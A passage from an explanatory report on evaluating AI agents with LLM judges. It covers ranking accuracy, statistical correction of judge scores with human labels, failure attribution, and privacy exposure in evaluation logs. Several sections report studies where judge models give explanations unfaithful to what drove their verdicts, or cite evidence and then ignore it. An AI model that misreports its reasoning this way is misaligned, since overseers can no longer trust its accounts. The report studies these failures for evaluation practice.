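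| Wordle | 0.41 | 0.96 | 87% |
| Data extraction (named entities) | 0.08 | 0.75 | 82% |
| Data extraction (NDAs) | 0.28 | 0.43 | 64% |
| Business management | 0.22 | 0.50 | 64% |

The graders did better on averages than on single runs in every task. But on two tasks they picked the better version only 64% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The versions differed in both prompts and underlying models, so many pairs were probably easier to tell apart than two successive releases of one agent.

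Independent studies also find that judges can rank well, but less dependably than Mishler's best results suggest. In the phone-agent study by Wang and colleagues, the most accurate judge's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking. It covered 24 combinations of four agents and six benchmarks, so some of the agreement may only reflect differences in benchmark difficulty. Changing the judge could move a combination by up to 13 places.

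*GAUGE* (2026) compared 25 agents on tasks whose results could be verified by code. Rankings by two leading judges, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each correlated with the verified ranking at 0.84 or higher. But both judges gave the top three places for customer satisfaction to GPT agents, although the GPT-5.4 agents ranked only seventh to ninth on verified results. *GAUGE* attributes this to a shared preference for the agents' style, though part of the discrepancy could be genuine because satisfaction and task success are different. The 11 best agents were nearly equal, and neither judge ranked them any better than the older Sonnet 4.5 did.

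*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five judges with human voters on 4,000 head-to-head contests between nine systems. The median kappa between judge and voters was only 0.217, but the median judge put 30 of the 36 pairs of systems in the same order as the voters did. A judge that agrees weakly with voters on single contests can therefore still rank systems fairly well. However, the best two judges matched the voters on 34 pairs and the worst on only 21, when guessing would match about 18. Two cheap models agreed with the voters more closely than two larger ones from Anthropic, so price would have been a bad guide to which judge to trust.

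A judge's accuracy can also be a bad guide to how well it ranks models. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) simulated a judge that was right only 60% of the time on a multiple-choice test but made its errors at random, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. GPT-4 was 84% accurate on the same test but badly distorted the ranking of stronger models. Dorner and colleagues prove that the ranking can be completely reversed on questions with two possible answers. If the stronger models correctly answer every question the judge does, they can differ only on questions the judge gets wrong. The judge marks their correct answers to those questions as errors, so the best model gets the lowest score.

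### Right order, wrong level

A judge that ranks two versions correctly is enough to choose between them, but a release gate compares a score with a threshold. If the threshold is 80%, agent B in the example meets it exactly, but the judge's score of 78% would block its release.

The errors can be much larger than two points. Lyu and Thompson (2026), in *Right Order, Wrong Scale*, compared 33 judge set-ups with workers who rated AI responses to tasks from their own occupations. The workers used a nine-point scale, where 7 or more meant the response was usable without edits, and accepted 61.1% of the 4,501 responses in the test set. The judges' acceptance rates ranged from 3.0% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 97.9% for Llama 3.3 70B, which gave nearly every response the same score.

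All 33 set-ups ordered responses to the same task better than chance, but not by a wide margin. The best one agreed with the workers on 65.8% of pairs, counting ties as half. A simple statistical model trained on 36,649 other ratings, using only the words in the response, reached 64.3%. How well a judge ordered responses was also a poor guide to whether its scores were at the right level. Opus and a fine-tuned model were both right on about 60% of pairs, but their average scores were 4.4 points apart. When Lyu and Thompson chose a judge by its ordering on half the tasks, its acceptance rate on the other half was off by 10.5 percentage points on average. Choosing by acceptance rate instead cut the error to 5.8 points.

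One of their results is evidence against the idea that averages are always safer. They changed a fine-tuned judge's instructions so that it graded all the responses to a task together, with examples, instead of grading each one alone. The correlation between its scores and the workers' ratings of single responses rose from 0.21 to 0.26, but the correlation with the workers' average ratings for whole occupations fell from 0.25 to 0.09. The new scores mostly reflected each response's rank within its set, which is little help in judging whether the whole set is good. The workers' averages were noisy, since each response had only one rating, but the same reversal appeared in a second sample with different tasks and workers.

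### Correcting the score with human labels

A team that knows s and f can recover the true success rate by rearranging the first formula:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

With f at 0.30 for both agents, this gives (0.72 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 70% for A and (0.78 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 80% for B. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. To estimate s and f, people label some runs that the judge has also graded. Dividing by s − f magnifies the uncertainty in these estimates. In simulations with 1,000 test cases and 200 labels, the 95% interval that Lee and colleagues propose contained the true rate about 95% of the time, while an interval around the judge's raw pass rate almost never did.

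Prediction-powered inference corrects the judge's average without estimating s and f. It takes that average over many runs and adds the average difference (human minus judge) on a labelled sample. Say the judge passes 78% of 1,000 runs by agent B. People and the judge both grade another 200 runs, and people pass 160 while the judge passes 156. The difference is 2 points, so the estimate is 80%. Now suppose agent A's failures are hard to spot, and the judge passes 81% of its 1,000 runs. In A's labelled sample of 200, people pass 140 and the judge passes 162. The difference is −11 points, so the estimate is 70%. The correction works for A because the labels come from A's own runs.

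The labelled runs must be a random sample, or the team must know how likely each run was to be chosen. If people label only runs that look suspicious, the difference they find between their labels and the judge's scores won't apply to the rest. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume that sampling doesn't depend on earlier results.

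A refinement called PPI++ gives the judge less weight when its verdicts carry little information. For agent B, with 1,000 runs graded by the judge alone and 200 by both, the variance formulas in these papers give the following margins:

| Method | 95% margin around B's 80% |
|---|---|
| Correction formula | ±8.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, unweighted | ±5.8 points |
| The 200 human labels alone | ±5.5 points |
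| Prediction-powered inference, weighted (PPI++) | ±4.7 points |

For a single agent, the correction formula is worse than ignoring the judge and using human labels alone. Lee and colleagues tested seven real judges on a benchmark of chatbot comparisons, and human labels alone would have been more precise every time. On an easier benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough for the formula to be more precise than human labels alone. The formula is mainly attractive because a team can measure s and f once and reuse them for any number of agents, if both values stay the same.

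### When to measure again

Suppose the team measures s and f on agent B and reuses them for A, whose failures are harder to spot. The formula gives a success rate of (0.81 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 85% for A. A's true rate is 70%, so the correction increases the error from 11 points to 15.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this with real judges and two small models that answered biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but Mistral Large's judgments put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same error rates for both models widened the gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49. In fact, s − f was 0.38 for Qwen but only 0.09 for Gemma, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Measuring the error rates separately gave an interval from 63 points behind to 53 ahead,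 too wide to show which model was more accurate. PPI++ with labels from each model correctly placed Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true lead.

Prediction-powered inference can't use one agent's labels to correct another agent's score either. In the original example, where f is 0.30 for both agents, the judge overrates A by two points. Subtracting those two points from B's 78% gives 76%, which is further from the true 80%.

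A new version of the agent therefore needs fresh labels from its own runs. A change in the tasks also requires fresh labels, because a judge that catches most errors on simple refunds may miss them on disputed ones. A new judge takes less work, since it can grade the runs that people have already labelled. Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and how much it differs between models, but warns that a small difference doesn't guarantee a safe comparison. On mathematics questions, the difference was compatible with zero, yet the shared correction still turned a near-tie into an apparently clear 8.9-point lead for the wrong model.

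Ameur and colleagues recommend auditing a random sample of every agent's runs. In their partly simulated test with four agents, a single correction shared by all agents was off by up to 24.5 points and never recovered the full ranking in 250 attempts. A method related to prediction-powered inference, using random audits, kept the bias below 0.3 points. Because they designed the test so that the judge's errors differed between agents, it doesn't show how often such differences occur in practice.

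Teams also tend to check results as they arrive and stop once one agent seems clearly ahead. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 audits of up to 3,000 runs and recalculated an ordinary 95% interval after every run. The interval contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the audits. An interval designed for repeated checking did so in 99.5%, but it was wider.

### How many human labels a judge can save

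How much a judge can reduce the number of human labels needed depends on ρ, the correlation between its verdicts and the correct ones. Even if the judge grades unlimited runs, the best correction reduces that number by at most a fraction ρ². For agent B, ρ² is 0.34, so the reduction is at most about a third.

Dorner and colleagues proved a limit on this saving for pass/fail grades. They assume the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the graded model succeeds. In that case ρ² is at most one half, so no unbiased correction can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half.

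The proof starts from the Cramér–Rao bound, a standard statistical limit on how precise any unbiased estimate can be. Weighted prediction-powered inference already reaches that limit. Dorner and colleagues then find the highest ρ² among all the judges that the assumption allows. This maximum approaches one half when the judge catches every failure and both judge and model are almost always right. Suppose the model fails 1% of the time and the judge is wrong 1% of the time. In the best case, the judge flags every failure plus an equal number of successes. Half its flags are then false alarms, and ρ² is just under one half.

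The proof treats the judge as a black box and assumes simple random sampling. Labelling more of the runs where the judge is least reliable could save somewhat more, although in the paper's experiments this rarely took the saving beyond half. The maximum saving also rises as the judge improves, reaching three-quarters if the judge makes half as many errors as the model. But a more accurate judge doesn't guarantee a large saving. The judge in the worked example is right about 86% of B's runs, more often than B succeeds, and it still saves only a third of the labels. Lyu and Thompson found almost no saving, because even after calibration the judges' scores explained at most 8.5% of the variation in workers' ratings.

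A judge is most likely to greatly reduce the number of human labels needed when checking a run is much easier than completing the task. For example, Ning and colleagues' phone-agent judge was given the user's hidden requirements. If its kappa of 0.94 held more widely, each human label combined with the judge's verdicts would be as informative as roughly eight human labels alone.

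## Why a score is hard to explain

A team can know a judge's error rates precisely and still not know what to do about a failed run. The complaint about explainability in VentureBeat's survey can mean that teams don't know why the judge gave its verdict, where in the run the agent went wrong, or what to change.

Suppose the refund agent pays a refund it should have refused. The booking tool returned two dates, one for the booking and one for the latest change, and the customer had changed seats the day before. At step 2, the agent mistook the date of the seat change for the booking date. It concluded that the customer was within the 24-hour limit and paid the refund at step 9.

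A state check fails this run because the database contains a refund that shouldn't be there. That fully explains the verdict but doesn't trace the error to step 2. An LLM judge might write that the agent broke the 24-hour rule, which is true but doesn't identify the misreading that led to the refund. An engineer who finds the misreading still has to choose between renaming the date field, adding an instruction and switching to another model.

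### Stated reasons and real causes

A judge's explanation is generated text, like the verdict itself. If the judge gives the verdict first, the written reasons cannot have influenced it. If the reasons come first, the verdict can depend on them, but also on anything else in the prompt, such as the length of the run. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict.

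One test of faithfulness is to change the evidence the judge cites. If the judge fails a run because the customer booked three days ago, a team can change the booking time to two hours ago throughout the trajectory and grade it again. The verdict should change to a pass. If it doesn't, either the booking time didn't matter or the judge had another sufficient reason that it left out.

Another test is to grade the same run repeatedly and compare the reasons. A judge's explanation is inconsistent if it fails the run all five times but cites the 24-hour rule three times and a skipped identity check twice.

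In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested five small open models that judged pairs of summaries. When they padded one summary with redundant text, the share of verdicts favouring it rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. Between 30% and 55% of the explanations used language that matched the padding, such as praise for detail. A reader of those explanations would have concluded that the padded summary won because it was thorough.

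They also labelled the summaries as written by a language model or by older software, then swapped the labels. The explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. About 43% of Mistral's explanations leaned towards the label, as did 25% to 35% of Llama's and at most 10% of the other three models'. The reported size of the changes is harder to believe, because it averaged 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0.5 means two texts are unrelated. In the padding test, the average was only 0.14 to 0.18.

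A judge may also recognise evidence without using it. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave fact-checking judges 150 claims with evidence on both sides and allowed them to answer "conflicting". Four judges still ruled one way on 21% to 48% of the claims. Xu then asked them, in a fresh conversation, whether each claim had evidence on both sides. The two judges with valid results here recognised the conflict in about two-thirds of the claims they had got wrong. These rates rely on the dataset's labels for mixed evidence, which nobody has independently confirmed.

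Research on language models in general gives some support. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked seven open models to name the legal authority behind a verdict, then replaced that authority with an unrelated one. The models named the correct authority at least two-thirds of the time, but replacing it changed at most 21.7% of verdicts on one benchmark and 30% to 76.7% on the others.

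Researchers also disagree about how to measure faithfulness. Some plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, in which case these tests overstate how often reasoning is unfaithful.

### Finding the failed step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, experts identified the responsible agent and the decisive error, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. The three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. Automated methods identified the responsible agent in at most 53.5% of runs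 and the exact step of the error in at most 14.2%.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several of them on part of the dataset. GPT-5.6 Terra found the exact step in 52.4% of the shorter runs, which average nine steps. On the longer runs, which average 29 steps, Claude Opus 4.8 did best with 39.3%, ahead of the newer Opus 5 with 35.7%.

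Judging by these percentages, there were only about 28 long runs, so the two Claude models' results differ by a single run. The 95% interval for Opus 4.8 is about 22% to 59%. The dataset has also been public since 2025, so newer models may have been trained on its labels.

Simple methods can match older LLM judges at finding where an agent failed. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) scored each step for error messages, repetition and drift from the task. On the longer runs, this method found the exact step 17.2% of the time, the same as a GPT-4o judge. On the shorter runs, the judge found it 30.2% of the time, compared with 12.7% for the simple method.

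High scores can also come from flaws in the test. Who&When Pro, a later dataset, contains 12,326 failed runs. According to *ReCast* (2026), its makers created each one by inserting an error into a successful run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, trained a simple classifier that scores each step without seeing the others. On 311 runs by one agent, it found every inserted error, while GPT-4.1 found 58.8%. The classifier couldn't compare a step with earlier ones, so it must have detected traces of the insertion.

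On another dataset, a similar classifier found 65.7% of inserted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% of inserted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. The inserted and natural errors came from different mixes of tasks, which may explain part of the difference. Still, a company that uses inserted errors to choose a fault-finding tool could easily pick the wrong one.

### Why the first visible error may not be the cause

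An agent can make a mistake long before anything looks wrong. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed coding runs by models from 2025. Half the runs contained their decisive error by step 7. Half were beyond recovery by about step 12, and half showed visible signs of trouble only by about step 16. A judge that looks for the first error message would therefore often blame a step well after the cause.

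*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a travel-planning run in which an agent recorded a hotel's nightly price as the total for two nights. A later check corrected an arithmetic mistake elsewhere in the budget but kept the wrong hotel price. Anyone looking for the first visible error would find the arithmetic mistake, which the system had already corrected.

One dataset has 1,140 failed runs, with an average of 156 steps per run and a median of 48 steps after the one that caused the failure. Five existing methods, all using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, found the exact step that caused the failure in 2.8% to 13.2% of these runs, compared with 30.4% to 36.4% on Who&When. The two datasets contain different tasks, so run length may not be the only reason for the difference. A new method reached 24.1%. It retrieves suspicious steps and checks whether each error was already present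 in the instructions the agent received.

People find this difficult too. Pairs of annotators for LongRCA Bench chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs chose steps more than 20 apart. Zhao and colleagues report much higher agreement, with kappas of 0.78 to 0.94, but their annotators started from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6, which probably brought their answers closer together.

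Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* that experts disagreed about the failing steps in up to about 60% of cases. They argue that benchmarks with a single accepted answer make models look worse than they are, and that models asked several times find many of the steps that experts choose. This is a fair objection to the low scores, although repeated attempts also give a model more chances to match one of the experts' answers.

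The right answer also depends on the definition of a cause. Suppose a second agent had to check the refund before payment and missed the wrong date. Under Who&When's definition, the cause is still step 2. Under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), it would be the missed check, because the system could have recovered until then. A clearer date field could address the first cause and a better checker the second, and a team might want both. Some failures have no decisive step. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes harm from many actions that were each reasonable on their own.

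### Judging every step of a run

In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared how LLM judges and people assessed each step taken by agents that operate a desktop computer. They divided 305 tasks into an average of about nine subgoals each. For every step, people recorded which subgoal the agent was pursuing and whether that subgoal was feasible. If it was, they also recorded whether the step advanced or completed it. The labelling took more than 5,000 hours.

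The table shows the results for GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning setting. The human scores come from comparing two people who labelled the same run independently. The measure, macro-F1, gives "yes" and "no" equal weight, so a judge can't score well by always choosing the more common answer.

| Question about each step | Judge | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Which subgoal is the agent pursuing? | 97.0 | 98.4 |
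| Did the step complete the subgoal? | 94.3 | 97.6 |
| Did the step make progress? | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Is the subgoal feasible? | 61.9 | 91.6 |

The judge was almost as reliable as a person about what the agent had completed, but much worse at recognising that something was impossible. People answered "not feasible" 15.3% of the time and the judge only 5.1%. With reasoning turned off, the judge gave that answer 9.7% of the time, so reasoning made it less likely to call something impossible. If a menu option doesn't exist, the fault lies in the task or the software, but a judge that treats the option as real will attribute the failure to the agent.

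Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that feasibility and progress are more subjective. People agreed with each other less on these questions, but still far more than the judge agreed with them. The judge cost about $250 in total, or 82 cents per task, while a person needed 5 to 20 hours per task. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models could handle hundreds of screenshots in one request, so other companies' judges might do better or worse.

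### From a low score to a repair

*Results-Actionability Gap* (van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) is based on interviews conducted between February and May 2025 with 19 people who build products on existing language models. They included researchers, designers, engineers, data scientists and marketers, at companies from tiny startups to the Fortune 500. Their products ranged from legal research tools to voice assistants for cars, and most were simpler than the agents discussed here.

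Seventeen of the 19 collected feedback from users, 15 worked with subject experts, 13 used automated tests, and 12 started with informal "vibe checks". Only three used LLM judges. Seventeen also struggled to turn their results into improvements, a problem van der Maden and colleagues call the results-actionability gap.

Sometimes the result was too general to act on. One tester found a training chatbot patronising, but the team couldn't tell from that whether to change the prompt, the persona or the length of the replies. Even a precise low score could have several causes, because the prompt, the model, its settings and document retrieval all interact. One participant described a fault caused by a combination of six components, which the team could diagnose only by building a separate set of tests.

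In other cases, better explanations wouldn't have helped. One participant asked whether the company would withdraw its product if too few answers were supported by the source documents, and nobody replied. A team can avoid this by deciding what each result will trigger before it runs the test. Another participant linked every test to a written requirement, so a failure at least showed which requirement the product had missed. The sample is too small to show how common these problems are.

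A more direct way to find out what to change is to try a change and run the agent again. *Dittany* (2026) describes an earlier system, DoVer, that tests suspected causes this way. For the refund agent, a team could correct the date at step 2 and let the run continue from there. If the agent then refuses the refund, the wrong date probably caused the failure.

One rerun isn't enough to confirm the cause, because an agent can respond differently to the same request. If the agent would have refused correctly 60% of the time anyway, five correct refusals in a row would happen by chance about 8% of the time. After confirming the cause, the team still has to test a new field name, an instruction and a different model on a wider set of requests to find the best repair.

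### Which remedies make verdicts more accurate?

Separate verdicts for each criterion show which requirement a run missed, but their accuracy depends on the question asked. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested explanations of denied requests. For example, an airline may have two grounds for refusing a refund, and the agent may mention only one. The stated reason is true, but the airline will still refuse the refund if the customer fixes only that problem.

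Three LLM judges rated whether the stated reasons were correct and gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. These ratings placed an explanation with valid advice above one without it only 56% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. One judge, Luna, reached 97% when asked whether changing exactly the facts mentioned would reverse the decision. It still reached 96% when the prompt included several questions, so the improvement came from the question's wording, not from asking it separately.

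General criteria can make a judge easier to mislead. In the padding test by Tapwal and colleagues, asking judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency increased their shift towards the padded summary to 9–14 points.

Quoted evidence makes a verdict easier to check, because code can confirm that the quotation appears in the trajectory. But a genuine quotation doesn't prove that the verdict depended on it. Tapwal and colleagues had judges write notes with quotations first, then score from those notes alone, which reduced the padding effect to at most two points. This is evidence that the judges resisted irrelevant cues, but not that they became more accurate, because the summaries in each pair had the same content and a judge that called every pair a tie would have done perfectly.

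*ProofPatch* (2026) measured the accuracy of a judge that checks whether a formal mathematical statement matches its plain-language version. Adding evidence from automated checks to the judge's prompt left accuracy almost unchanged, at 84.0% with the evidence and 84.5% without it. Letting the most reliable checks overrule the judge changed only seven verdicts, five of them for the better.

Using fixed rules to explain a verdict has better support. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes a system that matches patients to clinical trials. Language models extract the facts and translate the criteria into logic, and a program derives the decision. To judge an airline refund, a model could similarly extract the fare, the time of booking and who cancelled, and code could apply the airline's rule. The code could then list the facts it used and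 the smallest change that would reverse the verdict, such as the booking being less than 24 hours old.

On two benchmarks with a total of 915 pairs of patients and trials, this system made more accurate decisions than the alternatives, including systems that used only language models. But for 552 of the pairs, the "correct" answers came from a panel of GPT-5 judges, and a clinician checked only some of them. Fixed rules also don't prevent misreading. If the model extracts the date of the latest change, the code will apply the 24-hour rule to the wrong date. That date will appear in the list of facts, though, where a reviewer can spot the error.

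Agent judges, which gather evidence with tools, can show their checks too. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term only for judges that make explicit checks and use the results in the verdict. A judge that only adds model calls or votes doesn't qualify. A reviewer can repeat a judge's query of the refunds table if the company keeps a copy of the records as they were when the judge ran it. But the queries don't prove that the judge used the results properly, because a judge can recognise evidence and then ignore it.

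You et al. compared five such judges on three benchmarks and found uneven gains in accuracy. Those benchmarks mainly test preferences between answers, which may leave judges little to look up. On AJ-Bench, where judges can gather evidence, tools did help.

### When a tested grader needs no explanation

A grader with known error rates can be useful even if nobody can explain its verdicts. A team choosing between two versions of an agent needs to know how often the grader is wrong about each, and the team can estimate that better from human labels than from the grader's written reasons.

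Explanations can also create false confidence. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) used a short set of rules to summarise how an LLM judge detects harmful content. People found these explanations significantly more useful than those from a simpler method, but their understanding of the judge improved only marginally.

When somebody disputes a single decision, the judge's error rate can't show whether that decision was correct. In the earlier example of agent B, more than a third of the runs the judge rejected were successes. If a company reverses a refund because the judge rejected the run, the customer needs to know whether that particular rejection was correct. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* argues that a good track record alone can't make a decision accountable, because people must also be able to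 examine how it was reached and challenge it.

An auditor may need information that no grader has. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes which agent caused an outcome from who authorised the action. A misread date caused the mistaken refund, but the auditor may also ask who allowed the agent to pay without approval. The trajectory may not contain the answer, so the company has to record the agent's permissions separately.

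## How evaluation can expose private data

Checking or explaining a verdict requires a detailed record of the run, which often contains private data. Exposure of this data is the fourth complaint in VentureBeat's survey, and the main risk comes from the copies that evaluation creates. One refund request can leave copies with the airline, a monitoring platform, the company that runs the judge model and the people who label runs, and each may keep its copy for a different length of time.

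### What a trajectory contains

Unlike a chatbot's log, an agent's trajectory contains whatever its tools returned as well as the conversation with the customer. An agent deciding on a refund needs to know the fare, the time of booking and who cancelled, but the booking tool may return the whole record, including the customer's date of birth, passport number and travelling companions, and a note that one companion uses a wheelchair. If the agent searches by surname, the results may also include strangers' bookings. The customer typed none of this and has no reason to expect it in a test suite.

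The trajectory may also contain credentials. The agent sends the booking system a key or token to prove it has permission, and logging software that records the full request will record the key too. Anyone who reads the log may be able to use the key to look up other customers until it expires.

Agents that operate a phone or computer produce screenshots, which capture everything on the screen, including messages unrelated to the task. Simple software can find a card number in text, but finding one in a screenshot requires extracting the text from the image first.

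### The monitoring platform

Many companies send trajectories to a platform that stores, displays and grades them. Developers, product managers and anyone else with the right account can read them there. LangChain's LangSmith, for example, keeps trajectories for either 14 or 400 days.

Grading a run can move it from the shorter retention period to the longer one. According to LangChain, runs in LangSmith experiments get the longer period by default, and an automatic grader can extend retention for every run it matches. If it grades whole conversations, it extends retention for every run in the conversation. An airline that thinks it deletes trajectories after two weeks could therefore be keeping the graded ones for more than a year. Enterprise customers can block the longer period without turning off evaluation, but they have to switch the block on.

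### The company that runs the judge

The company that runs an LLM judge receives every trajectory the judge grades. OpenAI does not train on data sent through its developer API unless the customer opts in. Google makes a similar promise for logs from paid Gemini projects in *Data logging and sharing*. However, a provider can keep data without training on it. The retention periods below also draw on Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and *Covered Models*, and Google's *Additional usage policies*, all as of 2026.

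| Judge model | Usual retention | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models | Up to 30 days in abuse-monitoring logs | Evaluation and batch jobs stay until the customer deletes them |
| Most Claude models | Up to 30 days | Up to 2 years for content flagged as a violation, 5 years for feedback |
| Claude Fable and Mythos, from version 5 | At least 30 days | Longer during a safety investigation; some customers can get zero retention for a limited time |
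| Gemini models | 55 days for abuse monitoring | Datasets that the customer saves have no set limit |

Automated systems scan most of this material for misuse. At Google, authorised employees may read what those systems flag.

Customers with strict privacy requirements can apply for zero data retention, under which the provider doesn't store the content of requests, but it doesn't cover every way of using a model. With OpenAI's approval, an airline can send runs to a judge one at a time and leave no stored copy. If it uploads the same runs to OpenAI's evaluation tool or processes them as a batch, OpenAI stores them until somebody deletes them. Google also keeps uploaded files and some cached material under its version of zero retention. If an agent judge calls outside tools, the companies that run those tools have their own rules for handling data.

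Even under zero retention, OpenAI also keeps images for manual review if its software flags them as possible child sexual abuse material. If the software wrongly flags a screenshot that contains a customer's record, a reviewer could see that record.

The most capable judge models can come with the strictest data retention rules. Anthropic keeps data from its Fable and Mythos models, even when customers use them through another company's cloud, because some kinds of misuse show up only across many requests. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted this with an OpenAI system designed to detect such patterns without keeping the data. Both companies now have plans that let customers hold the monitoring data in their own storage, and Anthropic's began to roll out in autumn 2026.

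Default settings and discounts can also increase the risk of exposing private data. Logging is on by default for Gemini projects created since 26 October 2026, so a team that sets up a new project for its judge will store every graded trajectory unless it changes the setting. These logs are private to the customer and separate from the abuse-monitoring logs. Google also offers up to 50% off some models to developers who let it use their data to improve its products, including by training models. The discount is tempting because grading thousands of runs is expensive, but Google tells developers not to send personal information under this plan.

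A court order can also override a provider's promise to delete data. In May 2025, a US court hearing copyright claims by The New York Times and others ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. The order covered API customers without a zero-retention agreement, and the duty to keep new logs ended that September. If an airline used an OpenAI model as a judge that summer, OpenAI could have had to keep the model's verdicts, including any customer details they quoted, for a lawsuit that didn't involve the airline.

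### Labellers and test cases

Each new version of an agent needs fresh human labels, so the number of customers affected grows with each release. If a team labels 200 runs per version and releases a version every two weeks, its labellers read about 5,200 runs a year. The labellers, who may be employees or contractors, see whatever the tools returned in those runs. If they give feedback in a model provider's own interface, the provider may also keep the data. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback such as a "thumbs down" click for five years.

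When an agent mishandles a request, a sensible team saves the run as a test case so that later versions don't repeat the mistake. That copy often outlasts the original. Google's *Logs and datasets* suggests using saved logs to build evaluation sets that represent real usage, and those sets don't expire. LangChain also keeps datasets indefinitely. Langfuse, another monitoring platform, deletes the original run when a project's time limit passes but keeps the copy in the dataset, according to its *Data Retention*.

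Teams also tend to save unusual cases, which are the easiest to trace to a person. Removing the name from a refund request does little to hide the customer's identity if they missed the flight because of an accident that was in the news. Parts of the record can also spread beyond the dataset, since a judge that quotes evidence for its verdict copies that text into the results. If the team uses a real run as an example in the judge's prompt, every later grading sends that customer's data to the provider again.

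### What data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has no special rules for evaluating agents, but its general principles apply to every copy of personal data. Under purpose limitation, a company that collects data for one purpose may not reuse it for an incompatible one. Checking whether the refund agent treats customers correctly is close to the original purpose. Letting another company train a general-purpose model on the same conversations is much harder to defend.

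The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary". A judge that checks the 24-hour rule needs the booking time but not the passport number. The GDPR also limits how long a company may keep data in identifiable form, which is hard to reconcile with keeping a test set indefinitely. If a customer has the right to have their data erased, the airline must be able to find the copies in its datasets and exported spreadsheets too.

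The airline is the controller, meaning it decides why and how to use the data. The monitoring platform and the judge's provider are normally processors, which may use the data only on the airline's documented instructions and under a contract. If the platform sends runs to a judge model on the airline's behalf, the model's provider is another processor, and the platform needs the airline's authorisation to involve it. A processor that starts using the data for its own purposes becomes a controller for that use.

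Sending data outside the EU adds further conditions. OpenAI offers storage and processing in Europe to customers with approved retention controls, and charges 10% more for eligible models released since March 2026. The offer doesn't cover account or usage data, or how other companies that receive the run handle it.

### Documented exposures

In the clearest public case, hackers broke into a cloud account belonging to Braintrust, which sells a platform for evaluating and monitoring AI, in May 2026. According to SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach*, they probably accessed the keys that customers had stored there so that Braintrust could call AI models for them. Braintrust confirmed that the breach affected at least one customer, and three others reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models. Braintrust told all customers to replace their keys.

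The report mentions no stolen trajectories. But an evaluation platform often holds keys to several model providers, so one break-in can affect many companies' accounts. Depending on its permissions, a stolen key might also give access to files or evaluation data stored with a provider.

Researchers have also found serious flaws in LangSmith. The Hacker News (2025) described one in which an attacker could share an agent on the platform's public hub and route its traffic through their own server, which could capture the keys and prompts of people who used it. In December 2025, Miggo Security found another that could let an attacker take over a logged-in user's account if the user visited a malicious website. LangChain has fixed both. These were weaknesses that an attacker could have used, not known thefts of customer data.

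There is therefore little public evidence of harm from evaluation itself, and none of these cases shows a customer's private data reaching an outsider because a company graded an agent. Such leaks could have gone unnoticed or unreported, because a company may not notice that someone has read its logs, and a breach notice need not say whether the stolen records were there for evaluation. Evaluation doesn't account for all of the risk, since companies would log many of the same runs to fix faults even if they never graded them, but it adds to the risk by giving the data more readers, creating more copies and keeping them longer.

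A breach at Mixpanel, which provided web analytics for OpenAI's developer site, shows the value of sharing less data with suppliers. The intruders obtained limited data about some users, but OpenAI reports that the incident exposed no chats, API requests or keys.

### Testing whether the agent itself leaks data

An agent can also reveal private data while working, for example by telling one passenger why another cancelled. Evaluation can help find this fault in the agent. The judge needs to know which facts are private and who may receive them, because a fact can be fine to share with one person but not another.

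In *CI-Work*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) used 125 invented office tasks to test whether agents disclose private information. In each task, an agent searched simulated emails, chats and documents, then wrote to a colleague or an outside contact. The material normally included four facts that the message needed and four that the recipient should not see. The judge received each fact separately and decided whether the agent had disclosed it.

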